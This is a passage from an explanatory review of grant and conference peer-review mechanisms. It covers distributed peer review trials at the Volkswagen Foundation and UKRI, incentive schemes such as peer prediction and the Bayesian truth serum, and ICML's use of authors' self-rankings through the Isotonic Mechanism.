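| Stage of the panel process | Proposals left | Applicants' choices left | Expected by chance |
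|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortlist | 70 | 9 | 5 |
| Panel discussion | 42 | 8 | 3 |
| Recommended for funding | 11 | 3 | 0.8 |

Three shared winners is a small overlap, but chance alone would produce three or more only about 3% of the time. Applicants and experts largely agreed on which proposals deserved a discussion, but hardly agreed on which of those should win. If the panel had drawn its 11 winners by lot from the 42 proposals it discussed, about two of the eight that applicants had also chosen would have won, compared with the three that did. Both groups gave most weight to originality, so they didn't seem to be using different criteria.

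The applicants' own decision was also unstable. The evaluators drew 500 new samples from the existing reviews and recalculated the winners each time. On average, 5.49 of the original ten won again. Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators, reports that 74% of proposals won at least once and none won every time. A second trial with new reviewers would probably select fewer than 5.49 of the original winners, because the samples reused the reviews that had picked them.

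The evaluators have published conflicting figures for the source of this instability. The abstract of *Applicants as reviewers* attributes 20.04% of the variation in scores to differences between reviewers, some of whom are harsher than others, and 8.87% to differences between proposals. Stafford's slides give 9.16% for reviewers and 19.14% for proposals. The slides' percentages look more reliable because they fit the underlying variances listed with them (0.20 and 0.42). The remaining variation, more than 70% in both sets of figures, reflects how particular reviewers reacted to particular proposals, along with noise.

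Based on the slides' figures, the average of ten reviews would typically differ by about 0.4 points, on a nine-point scale, from the average a proposal would receive over many reviews. These long-run averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.65 points across proposals. Ten reviews are therefore enough to separate strong proposals from weak ones, but not the tenth best from the fifteenth. Halving the error would take about 40 reviews per proposal.

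Stafford argues in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking. He guesses that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact. More reviews should still bring the average closer to a settled value, but that value would depend on how many reviewers of each kind took part.

These results don't show which system chose better research. The applicants weren't necessarily wrong where they disagreed with the panel, because a second panel might have disagreed with it too, and nobody ran one to find out. Stafford cites Dutch research in which two panels judging the same proposals agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. The foundation could eventually compare the seven projects that only the applicants chose with the eight that only the panel chose, but those are far too few to show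 which system chose better.

The evaluators found no sign of strategic marking in the scores, and reviewers often gave rivals top marks, though Stafford, in notes on the interviews, mentioned "some evidence of gaming". Reviewers had little to gain from marking a rival down. Giving a 2 instead of a 6 would lower an average of ten scores by 0.4 points, or less if the trimming removed the low score. This would help the reviewer only if the rival ranked just above them and near the cut-off, which no applicant could know.

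Reviewing by applicants took six weeks instead of 13 or 14, according to *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025). It also took about six times as much work in total. Stafford counts 1,763 hours for the applicants and 279 for the panel and staff. The foundation solved its shortage of reviewers by spreading this work over many more people. Each applicant spent about five and a half hours on reviews, while a panellist spent 19.5 hours on assessments and the meeting.

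### The UK trial

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, used distributed peer review in 2025 to award fellowships for studying how AI is changing science. According to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*, the process saved about three months and was 53–65% faster than typical UKRI calls. Unlike the Volkswagen Foundation, UKRI did not have an expert panel assess the same proposals, so the trial can't show whether experts would have picked different fellows. Some of the time saved may be due to other differences between this call and a typical one.

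The unit, which ran the trial, also measured reviewer agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This doesn't mean that the applicants became better judges. A measure that rises with the number of reviewers describes the reliability of their average score, and individual errors partly cancel out in an average. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has a reliability of

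*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A value of 0.4 for three reviews implies that *r* is about 0.18, and the formula predicts 0.67 for nine reviews, close to what the unit found. The gain came from having more reviews, which distributed peer review makes easier to get. As Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* points out, a funder that relies on outside experts would struggle to find nine reviewers for each proposal.

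For the trial, UKRI (2025) divided applicants into two groups that reviewed each other's proposals, and assured them that they were not competing with the people they reviewed. But the rules also called for a final ranking by average score and did not specify a separate ranking for each group. If both groups were ranked together, an applicant could still move up by giving the other group low scores.

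### Are UKRI's new rules impartial?

UKRI closed this gap in its August 2026 rules for a call on sustainable AI. Under *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review*, reviewers in each of two pools assess only the other pool's proposals, and each pool has its own ranking. The scores Ann gives therefore can't change her place in her own pool. Up to this point the procedure is impartial, for the same reason as the partitioning rules in the previous section.

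UKRI also prevents any two reviewers from assessing each other. The 2025 rules banned circles of three as well. The new rules omit that ban, but it is no longer necessary. Every review crosses from one pool to the other, so a circle must have an even number of people, though circles of four are still possible.

Later steps can let the scores Ann gives affect her own chances again. UKRI sorts the ranked proposals into three tiers: priority for funding, possible funding and rejection. The procedure remains impartial if UKRI fixes the number of places in each pool's tiers beforehand, but the rules don't guarantee this. Suppose UKRI has money for one more project and compares Ann's average of 4.9 with Ben's 5.0 in the other pool. If Ann is one of Ben's eight reviewers and gives him 3 instead of 5, his average falls to 4.75 and her project is funded instead of his.

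Portfolio balancing creates a similar problem. UKRI may adjust its choices to spread money across research areas, regions and institutions. If Ann and Ben both work on low-power chips and UKRI wants only one such project, Ann gains by pushing Ben into the bottom tier, even though they are in different pools.

The penalties openly break impartiality, because an applicant who gives consistently low scores without clear justification can lose their own chance of a grant. This deters crude sabotage, but not a reviewer who takes the trouble to write plausible criticisms, and nearly every proposal has real weaknesses to criticise. It also gives honest reviewers a reason to be generous, because the rules penalise unjustified low scores much more explicitly than unjustified high ones. When scores diverge markedly, moderators may exclude some reviews, so a reviewer with an unusual opinion may be tempted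 to move their score towards the expected average, much as under Merrifield and Saari's bonus.

UKRI could make the procedure strictly impartial by fixing the number of grants for each pool, balancing each portfolio separately, and punishing bad reviewers without affecting the current competition. But it would have to fund weaker projects whenever one pool was better than the other, and would lose its strongest deterrent to careless reviewing. The present rules may be a reasonable compromise. To exploit the remaining loophole, Ann would need to know that Ben was close to a boundary and that she would gain from his loss.

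UKRI plans to use distributed peer review more widely from October 2026 for calls that attract many applications. It has also tried a more limited version in the Pioneer Awards, a £5 million biology scheme, where applicants' reviews only helped to decide which proposals went to an expert panel, according to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review*. The Volkswagen results give this arrangement some support, since applicants and experts agreed much more on the shortlist than on the winners. However, the funder still has to recruit a panel, and applicants from different pools become direct rivals again once the panel compares them.

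## Rewarding honest reviews when no answer can be checked

An impartial selection rule removes a reviewer's reason to mark down rivals, but it doesn't reward careful reading. A funder could pay for accurate reviews if it could recognise them, but usually nobody knows how good a proposal is. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to pay reviewers by comparing their reports with each other. Their methods grew out of an older way of paying forecasters, whose predictions can be checked once the outcome is known.

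### Paying forecasters

Suppose a journal asks a reviewer how likely a study is to replicate, and somebody later repeats the study. The journal could pay the reviewer an amount equal to the probability they gave to the actual result. A reviewer who believes the chance of replication is 70% would then expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for answering honestly, but 0.70 for claiming to be certain that the study will replicate.

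A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which an honest forecast has the highest expected score. The quadratic rule doubles the probability given to the actual result, then subtracts the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. If the reviewer forecasts success with probability *q*, the scores are:

- 2*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if the study replicates
- 2(1 − *q*) − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if it doesn't

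For a reviewer who really believes the probability is *p*, the expected score works out as

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The reviewer controls only *q*, and maximizes the expected score by reporting *q* = *p*, which makes the last term zero. If the reviewer believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.58 for an honest forecast, 0.50 for a forecast of 50%, and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%.

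### Why paying for agreement fails

Most reviews contain no prediction that anyone can check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons. Quality may have no objective measure, or the evidence may arrive too late to motivate the reviewer. The reviewer may also control the result. For example, someone who can veto a candidate's admission can safely predict a rejection.

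The journal can still compare one review with another. Suppose 90% of the papers it receives are good, each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time, and it pays reviewers who agree. Ann reads a paper and thinks it's bad. Out of 100 papers, she would think 18 of the 90 good ones and 8 of the 10 bad ones were bad. So a paper she thinks is bad still has an 18/26, or 69%, chance of being good. The chance that her colleague Ben reports "good" is then 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 62%. Ann is more likely to get paid if she reports "good" too. Other reviewers can make the same calculation, so they all end up reporting "good".

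### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Ann's impression does tell her something about Ben's. If she had liked the paper, she would have put his chance of reporting "good" at 78% instead of 62%. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, *peer prediction*, uses this difference. Ann still reports only "good" or "bad". The journal translates her report into a forecast of Ben's report, 78% or 62%, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The quadratic rule gives these scores:

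| | Ben reports "good" | Ben reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "good" | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| Ann reports "bad" | 0.70 | 0.24 |

If Ann thinks the paper is bad, she expects a score of 0.53 for saying so and 0.47 for writing "good". If she thinks it is good, she expects 0.66 for saying so and 0.60 for writing "bad". She doesn't have to calculate any of this. Provided Ben is honest, she does best by reporting her real impression, because the journal then scores the forecast she believes.

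The method works only if different impressions lead to different forecasts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI tools for economic theory, describes a grading scheme that didn't meet this condition. The scheme scored graders against a number constructed to be independent of what they had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty.

### What the journal has to know and pay

The journal must know the 90% and the 80%, and Ann must agree with both figures. Suppose she recognises the authors and knows that 97% of their papers are good. After a bad impression, she puts Ben's chance of reporting "good" at 73%. That is closer to 78% than to 62%, so she writes "good". Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest letting reviewers report such background knowledge separately, ideally before they read the paper. But a reviewer may know things the form doesn't ask about. For example, an economist on a mixed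 panel may have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think, and adjust her report to match.

The payments may also have to be large. If Ann writes "good" on every paper without reading it, she expects 0.611 points per paper. If she reads each paper and reports honestly, she expects only 0.626. If reading a paper takes $100 worth of her time, a point must be worth about $6,800 for reading to be worthwhile. When Ben reports "bad", Ann's choice between "good" and "bad" would then change her pay by about $3,200. A payment table designed for exactly these numbers could cut that difference to about $2,300, but her pay would still depend heavily on luck. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that good incentives aren't enough to make a rule suitable for a particular use.

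Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that larger payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest. In this example, though, lying lowers Ann's score by only 0.057 points on average. If she stood to gain $1,000 from a false report, a point would have to be worth about $17,600 to keep her honest.

The journal needn't supply all this money. With at least three reviewers, it can subtract from each one's score the score of another reviewer whom they can't influence, so that the payments add up to zero.

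### Prelec's truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced a method that doesn't require the organiser to know the odds of each answer. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The predictions earn a separate score for accuracy.

Suppose many reviewers read the same paper. Those who dislike it predict that 38% will report "bad", and those who like it predict 22%. If the paper is bad, 80% report "bad", far above the average prediction of about 35%. If it is good, 20% report "bad", slightly below the average prediction of 25%. A reviewer who reports "bad" therefore gains a lot if the paper is bad and loses a little if it is good.

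Prelec's formula scores an answer by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. Ann dislikes the paper but thinks it is probably good, and she believes most of the crowd will disagree with her. Her expected score is still higher for reporting "bad" (0.13) than for reporting "good" (−0.31), because the possible gain from reporting "bad" outweighs the more likely loss.

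Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that this guarantee needs a very large number of respondents, whereas a paper usually has only a few reviewers. A later version works for small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer.

### When everyone writes "good"

The original peer prediction method has the same weakness. If Ben writes "good" on every paper without reading it, Ann gets 0.91 for doing the same and 0.70 for writing "bad". Everyone writing "good" is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 0.91 per paper, compared with an average of 0.63 for honest reviewing. Theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the reports don't depend on what anyone has seen. If the payments add up to zero, reviewers can't all make extra money this way, but they still avoid the work of reading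 the papers.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for the case of two reviewers, one paper and two possible answers. If reviewers report only their answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) reports that Yuqing Kong, Katrina Ligett and Grant Schoenebeck found a way to make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium when there are more reviewers, but the organiser must know the odds exactly.

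Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that reviewers often read several papers. Suppose Ann and Ben both review paper 1, Ann also reviews paper 2, and Ben also reviews paper 3. Each gains a point if they agree about paper 1, and loses a point if Ann's report on paper 2 matches Ben's report on paper 3. Because those reports are about different papers, how often they match shows only how often Ann and Ben would agree by chance.

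If Ann and Ben always write "good", they gain a point and lose a point, so they score zero. They also average zero if they toss coins. If they are honest, they agree about A 68% of the time and match on B and C 61.5% of the time, so they gain 0.065 points on average.

The rule also rewards honest reports of unpopular opinions. When Ann dislikes a paper, a "good" report has a 62% chance of matching Ben's report on that paper, but a 74% chance of matching his report on a different one. A "bad" report has a 38% chance of matching on the same paper and a 26% chance on a different one, so on average it earns more than it loses.

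Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives reviewers a higher reward. The organiser doesn't need to know the 90% or the 80%. But reviewers must not know whom they will be compared with, and the papers must look alike before anyone reads them.

When a scale has more than two grades, reviewers can sometimes gain by merging some of them. On a five-point scale, someone who would give a paper 1 knows that a colleague is more likely than usual to give it 1 or 2. If both agree to write 1 whenever they mean 1 or 2, they match more often. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. The pattern of grades ruled out a gain from such merging for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

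Their solution, *Correlated Agreement*, counts some different grades as a match. For each pair of grades *i* and *j*, the organiser works out

Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *P*(*i* and *j* on the same paper) − *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*)

and counts the pair as a match if Δ*ᵢⱼ* is positive. A reviewer's expected pay is the sum of Δ over all the pairs of impressions that lead to a match. Honest reviewers collect every positive Δ and no negative ones, so no other strategy can pay more. A reviewer who ignores the papers gets zero on average, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero. Some dishonest strategies may pay as much as honesty, but only if the reviewers actually read the papers. The organiser needs to know which grades tend to occur together, or must estimate this from a large number of reports.

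### What online workers did

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested how people choose between honest and uninformative equilibria. In their online game, each player secretly received a sweet from a house where either 20% or 70% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears. Players then claimed to have one kind or the other, and their pay depended on everyone's claims. Groups played for 20 or 30 rounds under one of four payment rules.

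| Players | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in honesty | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | 5% or fewer | 46% chose M&M's |
| 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | 36% chose gummy bears |
| 4 | $0.90 | $0.80, not an equilibrium | None | – |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% |

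The last two rules discouraged players from all making the same claim, but didn't make them honest. More than 400 other workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout the game.

In this game, payments meant to encourage honesty seem to have done the opposite. The comparison isn't perfect, because the workers on flat pay also couldn't see other people's claims. Honesty also took no effort in the game, whereas a reviewer has to read a paper before giving an honest opinion of it, and flat pay gives them no reason to read it. Gao and colleagues didn't test the rules that compare reports across several papers. Shnayder and colleagues mention another experiment, with many possible answers, in which uninformative reports did not appear to be a problem.

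### Shared shortcuts and spot checks

Comparing reports across papers doesn't stop reviewers from agreeing on a shortcut. Suppose half the papers come from famous universities, and Ann and Ben write "good" for those and "bad" for the rest. They always agree on the paper they share but only half the time on different papers, so they earn 0.5 points each, compared with 0.065 for honest reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because the reviewers in their model have no information about a paper except their opinion of its quality.

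Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, propose a simpler solution. The organiser compares a random sample of reports with a trusted evaluator's judgements and pays a flat amount for the rest. They show that this gives stronger incentives than many peer prediction rules and needs fewer trusted evaluations. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but the checks might be practical for a conference whose experienced editors already read some of the papers.

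### Paying for agreement on rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, showed that rewarding agreement can work if reviewers rank papers instead of grading them. For each pair of papers, a reviewer gains a point for putting them in the same order as a colleague and loses a point for the opposite order. If Ann ranks three papers A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1. With more colleagues, the organiser adds up the reviewer's scores against each of them.

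Asking reviewers to rank papers avoids the problem caused by most papers being good. Before anyone reads them, either paper in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. If Ann and Ben each order a pair correctly 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time. If Ann is rewarded for agreeing with Ben, she therefore does best to report the order she believes is right.

The proofs apply to what Chen and colleagues call *Bayesian stochastically order-consistent* models, which assume that:

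- the papers look alike in advance
- relabelling the papers would not change how reviewers judge them
- a reviewer is more likely to see any two papers in their true order than in the reverse order, whatever they think of the others

The Thurstone model, in which each reviewer sees a paper's true quality plus random noise, meets these conditions. So does the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. Reviewers can differ in accuracy.

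In these models, if Ann's colleagues are honest, an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any particular score as a dishonest one. This guarantee is stronger than having the highest average score, and it matters if, say, she needs a minimum score to be invited back. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and swaps neighbouring papers that Ann believes are in the wrong order until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison, and her colleagues are more likely to agree with the corrected order. The same result holds if reviewers name only a fixed number of best papers or sort papers into tiers of fixed sizes. When reviewers read different sets of papers, the organiser must score each reviewer against one randomly chosen colleague, because adding up several scores can break the guarantee.

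Reviewers could still agree perfectly if they all ranked the papers by submission number. Chen and colleagues suggest showing each reviewer the items under shuffled labels. If reviewers then have no common way to refer to an item, they earn the most by being honest, although they would earn just as much if they all reversed their honest rankings. But papers keep their titles, so reviewers could rank them alphabetically. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might also rank papers by the authors' institutions, a possibility their assumptions exclude. The assumptions also exclude cases like the telescope bonus example, where Ann knew that her colleagues would underrate the best proposal.

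Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on survey data in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The more they scrambled one person's sushi ranking, the less the rule paid that person on average. This suggests that the payments reflect the quality of a ranking. It doesn't show that they would make anyone more honest, because people had ranked the sushi before the rule existed.

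### Use in peer review

No journal, conference or funder appears to have paid reviewers by peer prediction. The US National Science Foundation's 2013 pilot came close, but it rewarded reviewers simply for agreeing with one another, and the reward was a better chance of a grant. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, proposed rewarding conference reviewers with credits, but said that many questions needed answers before anyone could use their system.

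In 2012, Leslie John and colleagues used Prelec's truth serum in an anonymous survey that asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues report that those who answered under the truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. That is encouraging if the extra admissions were true, but the psychologists already knew what they had done, whereas a reviewer first has to work to form an opinion.

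## Asking authors to rank their own papers

Peer prediction is meant to get better information from reviewers, but the author often knows more about a paper than any reviewer, including which results barely worked. A conference can't just ask authors to score their own papers, because they would all claim the top score. In machine learning, though, many authors submit several papers to the same conference, and an author who has to rank them can't put every paper first.

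### How the Isotonic Mechanism works

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, analyses a rule that uses such a ranking to correct reviewers' scores. Under this rule, the *Isotonic Mechanism*, the author ranks their papers before seeing any reviews. Number the papers in the author's order, so that *y*₁ is the reviewers' score for the author's favourite and *yₙ* is the score for their least favourite. The conference then chooses adjusted scores *r*₁ to *rₙ* that

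minimise (*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*yₙ* − *rₙ*)², subject to *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ … ≥ *rₙ*

In other words, it changes the scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking.

Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give an example for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with four papers that scored 8, 7, 4 and 3:

| Paper | Reviewers' score | Author's rank | Adjusted score |
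|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The author and the reviewers disagree only about the order of B and C. The smallest change that removes the conflict is to give both papers their average score, 5.5. If that average had conflicted with a neighbouring paper's score, the rule would have averaged all three, and so on until no conflict remained. This averaging moves points between papers without changing the total, which is 22 in both columns.

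### Why honesty pays

Su assumes that the author wants to maximise *U*(*r*₁) + … + *U*(*rₙ*), where *U* never falls as the score rises and is *convex*, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. This might be true of an author who cares about prestige, since an oral presentation attracts slightly more attention than a poster, while a best-paper award can make a paper famous.

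Suppose *U* is the square of the score, and the reviewers' scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3 are correct. An honest ranking leaves them unchanged, for a total benefit of 138. If the author swaps B and C, their scores of 7 and 4 both become 5.5, and the total falls to 133.5. Reversing the whole ranking gives all four papers 5.5 and lowers the total to 121. Lying reduces the benefit because it evens out the scores, and an author with convex benefits prefers a high score and a low one to two middling ones.

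Real scores contain errors, so even an honest ranking sometimes leads to averaging, but a false one does more damage. Suppose an author's two papers deserve 6 and 4, and the reviewers score one of them 3 points too high, with each paper equally likely to be overrated.

| | Reviewers' scores | After an honest ranking | After a false ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better paper is lucky | 9 and 4 | 9 and 4 | 6.5 and 6.5 |
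| Weaker paper is lucky | 6 and 7 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 6 and 7 |

The scores total 13 in every case. An honest ranking keeps a 5-point gap between them half the time, and a a false one keeps a 1-point gap half the time. With squared benefits, the average benefit is 90.75 for honesty and 84.75 for lying. Su proves that honesty is also the best strategy on average for any number of papers and any convex *U*, provided the author knows the true order and the errors are as likely to fall on one paper as on another.

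A conference can't use this approach to find out *how much* better one paper is than another. Su shows that only questions that ask an author to compare their own papers can get honest answers from every author with convex benefits. An author with a single paper therefore has nothing useful to report. An author with many papers can sort them into groups, such as the top tenth and the next tenth, instead of ranking each one, and honesty is still the best choice.

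### When authors only count acceptances

Some authors only want as many acceptances as possible. Their benefit jumps when a score reaches the acceptance threshold and then stays flat, so it isn't convex and the proof doesn't apply.

Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, point out that an author with one outstanding paper and several borderline ones can exploit this by ranking the outstanding paper last. Suppose the conference accepts papers with an adjusted score of at least 6, and the reviewers give the outstanding paper 9 and three others 5.5 each. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the conference accepts only the outstanding one. If the author ranks it last, the rule averages all four scores to 6.375 and the conference accepts all four papers.

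The trick can backfire because the author has to submit the ranking before seeing the scores. If the outstanding paper gets only 7, the average is 5.875 and the conference rejects all four papers, including the one it would have accepted after an honest ranking.

Best-paper awards may suit the mechanism better. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, examined past results from ICLR and NeurIPS, two other large machine-learning conferences. The chance of acceptance levelled off at high scores, but the chance of winning an award kept rising at an increasing rate. They also prove that if each author can nominate only one paper for an award, honesty is the author's best strategy even without convex benefits. The author then gains nothing from using a strong paper to lift weaker ones.

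### The ICML 2023 experiment

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers contain useful information. Just after the submission deadline, they surveyed all the authors and asked those with several papers to rank them. They received 1,342 rankings, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 papers submitted to the conference.

Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers used other reviews as a stand-in. For each paper with at least two reviews, they picked one score at random, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and measured how far the adjusted score was from the average of the paper's other scores. They tried three ways of handling rankings from multiple co-authors.

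| Method | Average squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reviewer's score unchanged | 2.57 | – |
| Adjust the score separately for each author's ranking, then average the results | 1.97 | 23.5% |
| Use one author's ranking for each paper, giving priority to authors with the longest rankings | 2.02 | 21.3% |
| Group papers that share the same authors, then average within each group | 2.07 | 19.4% |

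The percentages understate the improvement in one respect, because the other reviews also contain errors, which no ranking could remove. But the gain in practice is probably smaller, because a conference normally averages three or four scores, which is more reliable than using one. Su and colleagues found that 32 of the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores had been chosen for oral presentations, compared with 31 of the 81 with the highest unadjusted scores. This comparison favours the unadjusted scores, since the people who chose the presentations had seen them.

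The experiment also measured quality by what other reviewers thought. If reviewers as a group undervalue a certain kind of paper, an author who judges it more accurately will look wrong.

Most importantly, Su and colleagues had told authors that the conference would not use the rankings in its decisions, so nobody had a reason to lie. The results are evidence that authors know something about the relative quality of their papers, but not that they would rank them honestly if the rankings affected acceptance. Only 59.4% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking in that case.

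### Did authors predict citations?

In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) later counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the ranked papers, the ones they could match exactly in a citation database. Authors' top-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. Chance alone would have produced about 11, because only 797 authors ranked the 1,527 papers, so about half the papers at most could have been ranked first, ties aside.

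Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The table compares each author's top and bottom papers by both measures, using the final review scores.

| | Top and bottom by author's ranking | Top and bottom by review score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, average citations | 27.4 and 13.8 | 25.6 and 17.6 |
| Accepted papers, 75th percentile | 21 and 15 | 21 and 15 |
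| Rejected papers, average citations | 12.4 and 6.4 | 10.0 and 9.2 |
| Rejected papers, 75th percentile | 8 and 5 | 7 and 6 |

For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it above their other submissions, but reviewers scored it below them. Because the comparison covers only 280 authors, this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the gap for authors' rankings and subtracts about the same from the gap for review scores. Without it, the gaps would be roughly 10 and 11, and review scores would do slightly better. The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, which authors' rankings separated much better than review scores did.

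Authors can also influence citations by promoting their favourite papers. The results held up after Su and colleagues allowed for self-citations and for how early authors had posted their papers online, but these adjustments don't account for promotion in talks and on social media.

### What ICML did in 2026

ICML used the mechanism in its review process for the first time in 2026, when it received 26,600 submissions. Su and Su, who were in charge of research integrity at the conference, describe the procedure:

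1. After the submission deadline, the conference invites authors with several papers to rank them. Taking part is optional, and authors can declare ties.
2. When the first review scores arrive, the conference calculates an adjusted score from each author's ranking. If a paper has several such scores, it averages them.
3. It takes the size of the difference between the adjusted score and the reviewers' average, ignoring whether the difference is positive or negative, and sorts papers into a few categories by this size.
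4. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers and recommend decisions, see each paper's category. They can re-examine the reviews, recruit an emergency reviewer, or do nothing.

No paper is accepted or rejected automatically. In the earlier example, B and C both have a difference of 1.5, so they would fall into the same category, and the area chair would not learn that the author thinks B is overrated and C is underrated. ICML gave area chairs from 13 to 23 March to find emergency reviewers.

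There is some evidence that the differences identify doubtful reviews. In the 2023 data, they tended to be larger when reviewers disagreed or had little confidence in their judgement. In 79% of cases, they also identified the paper whose reviews had most surprised its author, compared with 50% for disagreement between reviewers. This second result is weaker evidence, because the differences were based on the authors' own opinions.

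Su's proof doesn't cover this version. It assumes that authors benefit directly from higher adjusted scores, but here a large adjustment only draws attention to a paper, which might help or harm it. According to the 2023 study, averaging over co-authors, as ICML chose to do, also doesn't generally guarantee honesty, although using one author's ranking for each paper does under certain conditions. Authors can't easily predict what they would gain by lying, and this may protect the system better in practice than the theorem does. Authors who don't want their rankings to draw extra attention to their papers can rank them all equal, which leaves the scores unchanged.

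Su, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Rejoinder* in May 2026 that a randomised experiment was under way at ICML and that they expected to report findings later that year. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Objections and replies

The *Rejoinder* answers several groups of researchers who commented on the 2023 experiment. Some, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worried that professors would favour papers by students about to look for jobs. Others thought authors would favour their own first-author papers. Su and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't cover such motives. They argue that using rankings only to direct area chairs' attention gives authors less reason to lie than using them to decide acceptances.

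A second objection is that the mechanism helps prolific authors more, because a longer ranking contains more comparisons. In the 2023 data, it cut the average squared error by 54% for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, but by only 15% for authors with two papers. When Su and colleagues divided each author's papers by topic and adjusted the scores separately within each topic, the reductions were 38% and 18%, and the overall reduction was still about 21%.

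Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, add that people who submit only one paper can't take part, so newcomers may get less accurate evaluations. Su and colleagues reply that although only 24% of ICML's authors in 2023 had more than one paper, 77% of papers had at least one such author. The mechanism could therefore cover at most 77% of papers, and in the experiment authors ranked only 40%.

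If conferences used adjusted scores to decide acceptances, even honest authors might gain by submitting extra papers. Suppose an author's only serious paper scores 5.5, just below a threshold of 6, and the author adds a hastily written one and truthfully ranks it last. If the hasty paper scores 4, nothing changes. If it happens to score 7, both papers are adjusted to 6.25 and the conference accepts them. Adding a paper and ranking it last can raise the scores of the author's other papers but never lower them. This would encourage more submissions at conferences that already receive too many.

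Wang and Shi's other main objection is that Su's theory treats the ranking as a single event, while conferences take place every year. Authors could try different rankings, compare results and pass on what works. They could also submit a weak paper now and save a stronger one for the next conference. Su and colleagues agree that gaming could develop over several years. They recommend starting with low-stakes uses, introducing them at random or in stages, and watching how authors respond. They acknowledge that only experiments in which rankings have consequences can give credible evidence about strategic behaviour.

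Wang and Shi suggest using reviewers' rankings as well. If one reviewer is harsh and another generous, their scores aren't comparable, but each can still rank their assigned papers. In a simulation modelled on ICML 2023, averaging the scores gave a typical error of 0.85 points. Authors' rankings reduced it to 0.79, reviewers' rankings to 0.75, and both together to 0.71. But when all the simulated reviewers were equally harsh, using their rankings slightly increased the error. The simulated authors also ranked their papers perfectly, which real authors don't. In the 2023 experiment, co-authors disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which of two papers was better.

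### Reviewing an author's papers in order

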